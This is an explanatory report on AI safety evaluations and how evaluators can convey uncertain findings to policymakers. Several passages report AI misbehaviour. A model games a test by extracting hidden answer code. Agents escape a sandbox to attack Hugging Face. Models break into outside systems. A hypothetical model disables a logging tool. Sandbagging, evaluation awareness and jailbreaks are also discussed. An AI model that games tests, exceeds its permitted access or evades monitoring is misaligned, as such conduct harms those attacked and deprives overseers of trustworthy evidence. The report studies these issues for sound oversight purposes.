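# Communicating uncertain AI safety evaluation results to policymakers under time pressure

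## Who tests AI models, who decides, and why time is short

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers, governments and a few independent organisations run these tests on the most advanced systems, known as frontier models. Evaluators, who run or review the tests, pass the results to decision-makers, the ministers, officials, legislators and regulators who must decide whether to restrict a model, warn the public, patch a computer network, wait, or take no action. Decision-makers seldom see the test itself and usually rely on someone else's short account of it.

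### What evaluators test

Most testing starts with capability, which evaluators measure by giving the model tasks and counting how many it completes. In the simplest tests, experts write questions and a marking guide, a second language model grades the answers, and evaluators check its grades against human scores, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. More demanding tests run the model as an agent, using software that gives it tools and handles errors, and set it a job with many steps. To test hacking skills, AISI often hides a "flag" in a target computer system and has the model find it, which makes scoring automatic. In December 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that success on apprentice-level cyber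 tasks was around 50%, up from under 9% in 2023. Any such score depends on how much effort evaluators put into capability elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and extra training to get the model to show the most it can do.

Behavioural tests examine what a model does when it has some freedom in how it acts. A model may be able to deceive its operators but never do so. Evidence about behaviour sometimes turns up by accident. When the US nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) was measuring how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

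Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around the models. Safeguard tests measure how well these protections work against red-teamers, people who play the attacker. AISI measures how long its red-teamers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, though the red-teamers still found some way past every system they tested.

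Finally, human studies, usually called uplift studies, compare a group that attempts a task with the model to a group that uses ordinary tools such as internet search. The difference between their results is the uplift. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between whether a model is capable and whether it is useful to somebody with bad intentions. The two answers can differ. CSET cites an uplift study on planning biological attacks in which differences in the participants' own expertise mattered more than access to a language model.

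Uplift studies usually come closest to what a minister wants to know, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators can run them in only a few domains. Automated capability tests are quick and cover many domains, but they least resemble real use. When time is short, the first evidence to arrive therefore tends to be the least direct evidence about the harm in question.

### Who produces findings, and what they can compel

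Developers have the model, run the most tests and usually decide whether to release it. Some publish risk reports, which are written arguments about how much danger their models pose. In September 2026 the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

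AISI is part of the British government, which founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), says that the institute is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and will not designate any system as "safe". AISI has access to models before release only because developers agree to it, and that access can lapse. According to The Indian Express, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told reporters in October 2026 that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

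The American counterpart began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the official page of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses it. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that by May 2026 every major US developer had agreed to let the centre test models before release, but that the centre had no permanent basis in law. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers had often removed some or all of the safeguards from the versions tested so that testers could see the models' underlying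 ability. Six months later the centre looked weaker. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that it had $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, had no permanent head, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

The US government also tests models through its intelligence agencies. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, agencies build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other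 trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that developers can decline and that the access period may be too short to find the risk. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, leaving no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake.

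The system is voluntary in law but less so in practice. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before any advanced model's release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That bill and two others would give the government explicit power to block dangerous models. None was law as of 4 December 2026.

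METR has no legal powers, so it has to negotiate access to models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to give it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out before answering. Such access can come with limits on what METR publishes. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's notice that its November 2026 study of Anthropic was published with some key findings redacted.

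AISI, CAISI and METR can test a model when its developer gives them access, and they can report what they find, but they can't stop a release. The effect of their work depends on whether a decision-maker or the developer reads the findings and places the right amount of confidence in them.

### From test run to decision

A test run produces logs of every command the model ran and every answer it gave, along with a score for each task. Evaluators read a sample of the logs, look for faults in the test, and write an internal report that includes the methods and caveats. An adviser, typically an official who knows the subject but did not run the test, condenses the report into a briefing note of a page or two. The decision-maker reads the note or hears a summary of it in a meeting.

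The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that its quickest automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. The results then reach government by routes that differ between countries. In Britain, AISI's founding paper said it would send information to a central risk unit in its parent department, and directly to policymakers and regulators. In the United States, evaluators from several agencies give feedback through a taskforce that CAISI set up for national security concerns. Occasionally the public can see the whole route, as when Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter from AISI to a parliamentary committee in November 2026, which The Straits Times covered in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

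Evaluators often don't recommend what to do about their findings. The British government presented AISI's 2025 survey of model capabilities as evidence for decision-makers, without policy recommendations. Someone later in the process therefore has to work out what to do about the capabilities found. This is often the adviser, who has less technical knowledge than the evaluator and less authority than the minister.

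### Why time is short

Evaluators get days or weeks to test a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, collects the testing periods that evaluators and developers have disclosed. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025. It received a first checkpoint (a saved version of a model still in development) on 10 July and had preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, which left six days to act on the results. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The evaluators and their work differed, so the shorter periods do not establish a trend.

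Compare that with how long the work takes. The AI Security Institute described a plan with three levels of effort:

| Level of testing | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, possibly uplift studies | Several weeks |

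Evaluators move up a level only when they find something worrying at the level below. Evaluating a model that triggers every level would take longer than an eight-day or three-week window, and could well use up the 30 days in the American order. The models that most need careful study are therefore the most likely to be released before their evaluation is complete.

Asking developers for longer windows would help, but models also go out of date. METR's best-known finding, as Business Standard recounts in *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, is that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months over six years. By the time a careful half-year study is finished, few people may still use the model it tested. The pace has probably picked up since. According to thezvi's summary, METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic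 estimated recent progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Incidents leave officials no time to prepare a response. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted days, and Business Standard reports that hundreds of agents eventually joined in. An official who gets a call about such an attack on its first afternoon has to answer that same day. In October NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for such events, including ways to quickly cut off an agent, according to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*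 in The National Law Review.

At these moments, officials have to make statements before they have all the facts. When US developers disclosed discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use, three federal offices issued a joint statement on 2 December 2026. The offices judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Two days earlier, Burnham had told MPs that attackers used AI tools against Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, when the authorities had not established who the attackers were, as WSOC-TV reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

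### Provisional, thin and disputed findings

Officials tend to call any finding that reaches them in this state "uncertain", but such findings differ in ways that matter a lot to someone deciding whether to wait. The examples below are invented.

A finding is provisional when work that could overturn it is unfinished. Suppose a new model has attempted 140 of 200 hacking tasks and solved 63 of them (45%), while the previous model solved 60 of the full 200 (30%). Even if the new model fails every remaining task, it will finish with 31.5%, so the remaining tasks cannot put it below the previous model. But the comparison could still be reversed if the new model found leaked answers online, which nobody has checked yet. A good note includes the outstanding check, the day it will finish and the direction in which it could move the result, so that the decision-maker can judge whether the decision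 can wait until then.

A study can be complete and still provide little evidence. For example, twelve volunteers attempt a laboratory planning task, six with the model and six without. Four succeed with it and two without it. If the model gave no help, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 28% of the time. In this case, the note should lead with the number of volunteers. Waiting will not produce better evidence unless somebody pays for a larger study. Without one, policymakers have to decide whether to act on results from twelve people.

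A finding is disputed when competent people disagree about what the same evidence means. Suppose a model switches off a logging tool partway through a task. The records are complete, and the behaviour recurs in 40 out of 50 runs. One reviewer thinks the model was evading oversight, while another thinks it switched off the tool because the tool was blocking the task. Fifty more runs of the same test would not resolve the disagreement. The note to the minister should give both readings and say who holds each and why, rather than report a compromise such as "moderate concern", which neither reviewer believes. It should also name a test that would separate the two readings, such as repeating the task with a logging tool that doesn't block anything.

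Findings often fit more than one of these categories, and the note has to say when they do, because the wrong label misleads the decision-maker. An official who is told that a disputed finding is "provisional" will wait for an answer that is not coming. If a finding based on little evidence is called "disputed", the official will assume that somebody has evidence against it.

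## What a test result supports

Suppose evaluators finish a hacking test in which a new model solves 90 of 200 tasks, or 45%. The minister who receives the result wants to know whether the model will help criminals break into hospital computers. To get from the score to an answer, an adviser has to assume all of the following:

1. The model was not just lucky or unlucky on these 200 tasks.
2. The tasks resemble what criminals would do.
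3. Better prompts, better tools or more computing time would not raise the score much.
4. The model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use.
5. Criminals who have the model will do more damage than they would have done without it.

Statistics can estimate how much a result might vary by chance, but the other assumptions rest mostly on judgement. Researchers often leave out even the statistical estimate. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of the fairness of AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results were reported without one. The percentage could be higher or lower for tests of frontier models.

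### Sampling error

If the 200 tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on the whole pool runs from about 38% to 52%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate 95% of the time. Running every task ten times would show how much the model's performance varies between attempts, but would not add new tasks. If 50 of the tasks rely on the same trick, the effective sample size is smaller than 200.

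Chance is easiest to overlook when the count is zero. Say evaluators put a model in a situation where it could delete a user's files without permission. They run the situation 100 times, independently, and the model never deletes anything. If the true rate of deletion is *p*, the chance that all 100 runs are clean is (1 − *p*)^100. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean sweep would happen only 5% of the time:

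(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A model that deletes files in about 3% of such situations could still pass 100 test runs without deleting any. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and lowering it to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, a model that met this situation a million times a day would delete files about ten times a day.

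The 3% limit also depends on the runs being independent. If the 100 runs are ten scenarios repeated ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the evaluators have ten observations and the limit rises to about 26%. The limit also depends on the evaluators noticing every failure. If their monitoring software catches only half, the limit doubles to about 6%. AISI had this problem when it counted attempts to cheat in its own tests. It checked its monitor against examples that staff had identified by hand, and still told readers to treat the rates as lower bounds.

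Anthropic had a similar experience with a much larger search. In July 2026 it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and it found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. The second search is much better evidence than the first. But the count of three became public when the search behind it was incomplete, and readers could not have known that from the number alone.

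### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One verified success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but a failure has many possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or it may have had a poor prompt, too few tools or too little time. It may have refused, or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The task itself may have been broken. Evaluators have to rule out the other explanations before they can report that the model lacks the ability.

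The most common worry about a capability test is that the testers didn't draw out everything the model can do. In its 2025 report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that the model often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) replied that a very expensive setup, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts, might plausibly make the model reliable on many hour-long software tasks. METR didn't think this made Opus 4 dangerous, since such setups are costly and impractical, and sabotage would take far more than the ability to do hour-long tasks. But it does mean that Anthropic's result, which came from the tools its testers used, supports only a lower bound on what the model can do.

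A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, and users have far longer than evaluators to get more out of it. A finding that a model "cannot" do something should therefore come with a description of how hard the evaluators tried, including how many attempts they made, what tools they used, how much they spent, and whether they trained the model for the task. Without this, a minister cannot tell whether the search was thorough or brief.

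Evaluators also need to check successes, because a model can get the right result without using the skill that the task was meant to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in METR's test when it took an answer from hidden source code. Counting such runs as successes overstates the skill, but counting them as failures may understate it, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly.

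### The choice of tasks

A test can be free of sampling error and still measure the wrong thing. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, describes guidance that Anthropic published in November 2026 on this problem, known as construct validity. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it wouldn't help the people who needed it. Scores can also shift when test-writers switch from multiple-choice to open questions or change the order of the answers. A model may also handle a user's first message well but the fifth badly, and a test made of single questions won't detect this.

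Sometimes evaluators choose sensible tasks, but models become too capable for those tasks to measure them well. METR's time horizons are the best-known case. METR gives a model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) cautions that this is not how long a model can work on its own, since models usually finish much faster than people do. METR also wants readers to take the error bars seriously. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from its own results and recalculating the estimate each time.

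In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. According to the website Tokenfeed, METR estimated its time horizon as "at least" 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set were very long. To find the length at which a model starts failing half the time, evaluators need plenty of tasks around that length and beyond it. Five is too few, because a model that solves three out of five tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

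Based on the bottom of the interval, an adviser could fairly tell a minister that the model probably succeeds about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person a full working day. The adviser could not say whether the true figure is nearer 16 hours or 50, or whether the model is reliable at either length, since a 50% success rate means failing half the time. If a later model also scored "at least 16 hours", it might still be more capable, because both models would have reached the test's ceiling. The interval reflects only chance within METR's own set of tasks, and METR has revised its estimates as that set changed. METR has never offered the interval as a measure of how well software tasks represent other work.

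### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. Evaluators worry that models, like people, behave differently when they think they are being watched. Awareness matters most in tests of behaviour, where the evaluator wants to know what the model would choose to do when nobody is checking.

Safety tests can make models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about the test and what the tester might want. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The more obvious worry is that models behave better under test, which would lead evaluators to underestimate the danger. OpenAI found the result somewhat surprising, and its experiments suggest that what a model infers about the test's purpose partly explains it. Models that scored better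 in the tests still tended to do better in real use. If this holds up elsewhere, evaluators can trust such scores more for comparing two models than for estimating how often either one will misbehave.

Anthropic's break-ins also show that believing it is in a test can make a model behave worse. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

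Evaluation awareness is now so common that evaluators have trouble correcting for it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to a company statement quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

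A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, or changed its behaviour, so the 96% is not a rate of deception. But it does leave evaluators with very few cases for comparison in which the model showed no sign of suspicion. If they run 500 cases and the model raises the possibility of a test in 480, only 20 remain. Even if the model behaves well in all 20, its rate of misbehaviour when unsuspecting could still be as high as 14%. That estimate also assumes that the 20 cases resemble the rest, and that a model that doesn't mention a test hasn't noticed one.

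Running the same test more often won't help, because the model will recognise the extra runs too. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, though OpenAI notes that a setting that fools one generation of models may look artificial to the next. They can also rely more on evidence from outside the test. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, lists monitoring during use and investigation after incidents alongside audits before release. Monitoring and investigation won't have produced any evidence by the time a minister decides whether to allow a release.

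### From the test to the world

In the example of the minister and the hospitals, even if the model can solve 45% of realistic hacking tasks, the damage depends on how many criminals use it, what they could already do without it, how well hospitals defend themselves, and whether the defenders use the same model to find and fix their weak points first. The test measures only the model's hacking ability, so somebody other than the evaluators has to estimate the other factors.

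Studies with human experts also leave a gap. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes a study from Anthropic's November 2026 system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model. Teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. In one scenario, involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

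An adviser in a hurry could take from this study the headline that the model saves experts weeks of work, or that it has yet to help them produce a plan that graders think would succeed. Both are accurate, but they give opposite impressions. The time savings are based on people's estimates of what would have happened without the model, which is weaker evidence than an uplift study would give.

Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. Zvi agreed, but objected that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed it. Without a rule set in advance, the company has to judge what a score means, and outsiders can't check that judgement. Zvi calls this approach "vibes", but concedes that it usually leads to good decisions.

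More testing reduces some of these uncertainties but not others. Wilson and colleagues distinguish chance variation from lack of knowledge, and recommend that assessors accompany every probability with a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind it is. This is roughly the difference between probability and confidence. For the hospital question, the sampling error of seven percentage points either way is the only uncertainty given as a number, but it is the smallest of the minister's problems.

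### How doubt adds up in a safety argument

Developers combine many inferences like these into one argument that a model is safe enough. If an argument has seven independent steps that must all hold, and each is 95% likely to be right, the whole argument is right with probability 0.95^7, or about 70%. For the whole argument to be 95% likely to be right, each step would need to be about 99.3% likely to be right. That allows each step only about a 1 in 140 chance of being wrong, and very few judgements about a new model warrant that much certainty.

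If each of the seven steps has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 5% at most, whether or not the steps are independent. But one mistaken assumption can make several steps less likely to be right. If a model recognises tests and adjusts to them, the measurements of its abilities, its behaviour and the performance of the monitoring around it all become less reliable.

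Real arguments also contain backups, which can greatly reduce the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its case on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) with eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment does exist. To use invented numbers, if the misalignment had a 3% chance of existing and the company had a 60% chance of stopping the harm, the remaining risk would be 3% × 40%, or 1.2%, even though 60% would be far too low for a step with no backup.

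But a model that had hidden its aims from every test might also be unusually good at avoiding whatever was meant to stop it. If the 60% fell to 10% for such a model, the remaining risk would more than double, to 2.7%. Anthropic also has to claim that its list of ways things could go wrong is sufficient, and there is no obvious backup if that claim is wrong. The company names evaluation awareness among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

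### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has externally reviewed several of these arguments. For each major claim, it separately grades whether the developer explains the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim. This lets METR accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, as it did in May 2026.

In its February report, Anthropic had claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that the ability to do so was a good early indicator for other fields. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

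METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticized the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would therefore have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it negligible, even though 40% is much higher than "very low".

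Five of the sixteen survey participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR worried that staff might feel pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation, although the summaries it saw showed no sign of strong pressure. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also thought the survey's wording nudged people towards low answers, and its earlier trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work.

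The reasoning had gaps that a better survey would not have closed. Ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger, because AI could speed up research dramatically while humans still chose its overall direction. Anthropic had also given no explicit argument that AI research would become dangerous sooner than automated work in biology or hacking.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and by then the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A weak argument can have a true conclusion, but an official who hears only that "METR agrees" may infer that the developer's method works and rely on it before the next model's release, when there is no public use to make up for a poor survey.

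The objection about partial automation soon mattered. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but this time added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both statements can be true because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. A briefing note that reported only the low risk would mislead policymakers.

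In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's best guess, published in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

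The reason a model is safe affects how long agreement about its safety lasts. If it is safe because its safeguards work, a somewhat stronger model with the same safeguards may be safe too. If it is safe because it is not capable enough to be dangerous, the reassurance stops being valid as capabilities improve, and METR's measurements suggest that they improve within months. The "low risk" finding that a minister read in October was about models from July.

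Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. Even so, the internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside expert with only the public report, however carefully they read it, would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring and could not have found the mistake.

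Companies can legitimately withhold commercial secrets and information that could help people misuse a model. In its 2025 review, METR judged Anthropic's redactions reasonable, and some of the withheld material helped to support the company's case. So a reader who sees that something is missing can't tell whether it would strengthen or weaken the conclusion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and outsiders should not have to trust an evaluator's judgement on open scientific questions. Cotra accepts that full openness isn't possible. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, described its methods but left out the prompts and the code.

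## Stating probability, confidence and disagreement

Evaluators usually have to explain what a test result supports in a sentence or two, and they need to state both a probability and a level of confidence. Probability is how likely an event or claim is, given the evidence. Confidence is how good that evidence is, and so how easily new evidence could change the judgement. A minister who hears only "10%" doesn't know whether the figure comes from months of testing or from a hunch.

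### Two risks of 10%

Suppose red-teamers attack model A's safeguards 2,000 times and succeed 200 times. The chance that the next attack of this kind succeeds is about 10%, with a 95% interval from 8.7% to 11.3%. Model B came out yesterday, and nobody has attacked it yet. An experienced evaluator also estimates a 10% chance for model B, based on similar models, but gives this estimate no more weight than a test in which one of ten attacks succeeded.

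The red-teamers now try ten new attacks on each model, and three succeed against each. The estimated success rate for model A barely changes, from 10% to 10.1% (203 of 2,010 attacks), while the estimate for model B doubles from 10% to 20% (four of 20).

A minister who has to decide this afternoon, can learn nothing more and cares about a single attack should give the two original figures the same weight. The difference matters when the minister can wait or pay for a test, because an afternoon of testing would reveal a lot about model B and very little about model A. It also matters when thousands of people will attack. About a tenth of the attacks on model A will succeed, but the evaluator's guess for model B is compatible with a success rate anywhere from under 1% to about a third.

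Probability and confidence are not fully independent, though. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, called them "separate but not separable" in a 2019 paper that the US government released in 2024. An analyst can reasonably write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow with moderate confidence, but not that it will almost certainly invade with low confidence, because poor evidence gives no grounds for being nearly sure. The apparent exceptions involve rare events. An analyst who knows nothing about a particular hospital can still be nearly sure that hackers won't shut it down tomorrow, but only because the long record of hospitals operating normally is good evidence.

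### Words with numbers behind them

Most officials prefer words to percentages, but people can interpret the same words as very different odds. In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

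Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned numbers to a few phrases, and governments and scientific bodies have since adopted their own. American intelligence agencies must use the one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the "probability yardstick" that British analysts use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses the scale in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). Each column below runs from least to most likely, but terms in the same row are not equivalent.

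| Kent's table | US directive | UK yardstick | IPCC scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility: 0% | Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Almost certainly not: 7%, give or take 5 | Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Probably not: 30%, give or take 10 | Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
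| Chances about even: 50%, give or take 10 | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probable: 75%, give or take 12 | Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Almost certain: 93%, give or take 6 | Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
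| Certainty: 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

Readers who move between these systems can easily misinterpret a term. A 40% probability is "unlikely" on the American scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. The IPCC's bands also overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The British bands have gaps between them, so an analyst whose estimate is 22% has to choose a neighbouring band.

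For AI risk, verbal probability scales are weakest at the low end. A 4% chance of a catastrophe is forty times as likely as a 0.1% chance, but a British analyst would call both "remote". The American scale has no term for anything below 1%. The IPCC scale separates the two, but its lowest band covers both one in 200 and one in a million. Anyone reporting a small chance of a very large harm therefore needs to give the number.

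Developers' risk reports use similar words, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" in Anthropic's August 2026 report. A reader used to the American scale would take "very unlikely" to mean a probability of up to 20%, while one used to the IPCC's would take it to mean up to 10%. "Somewhat likely" is not on any of the four scales.

Kent wanted to reserve the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "distinct possibility", which imply odds without stating them. The UK government similarly objects to sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen". AI evaluators write many such sentences. For example, "the model could assist attackers" is also true of a search engine, and nobody can ever show it to be wrong.

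### Rating the evidence

Confidence scales are cruder. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An AI finding can do well on the first two criteria and badly on the third, since a developer may update the model or its tools next week. Alongside the rating, the analysts state where doubt remains, what effect it has and, where possible, how to reduce it.

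Mastrandrea and colleagues ask climate scientists to rate evidence and agreement separately before stating their confidence in a finding. They rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report those ratings without a confidence level. They may not use "about as likely as not" when they don't know the probability, because the phrase means that it lies between 33% and 66%.

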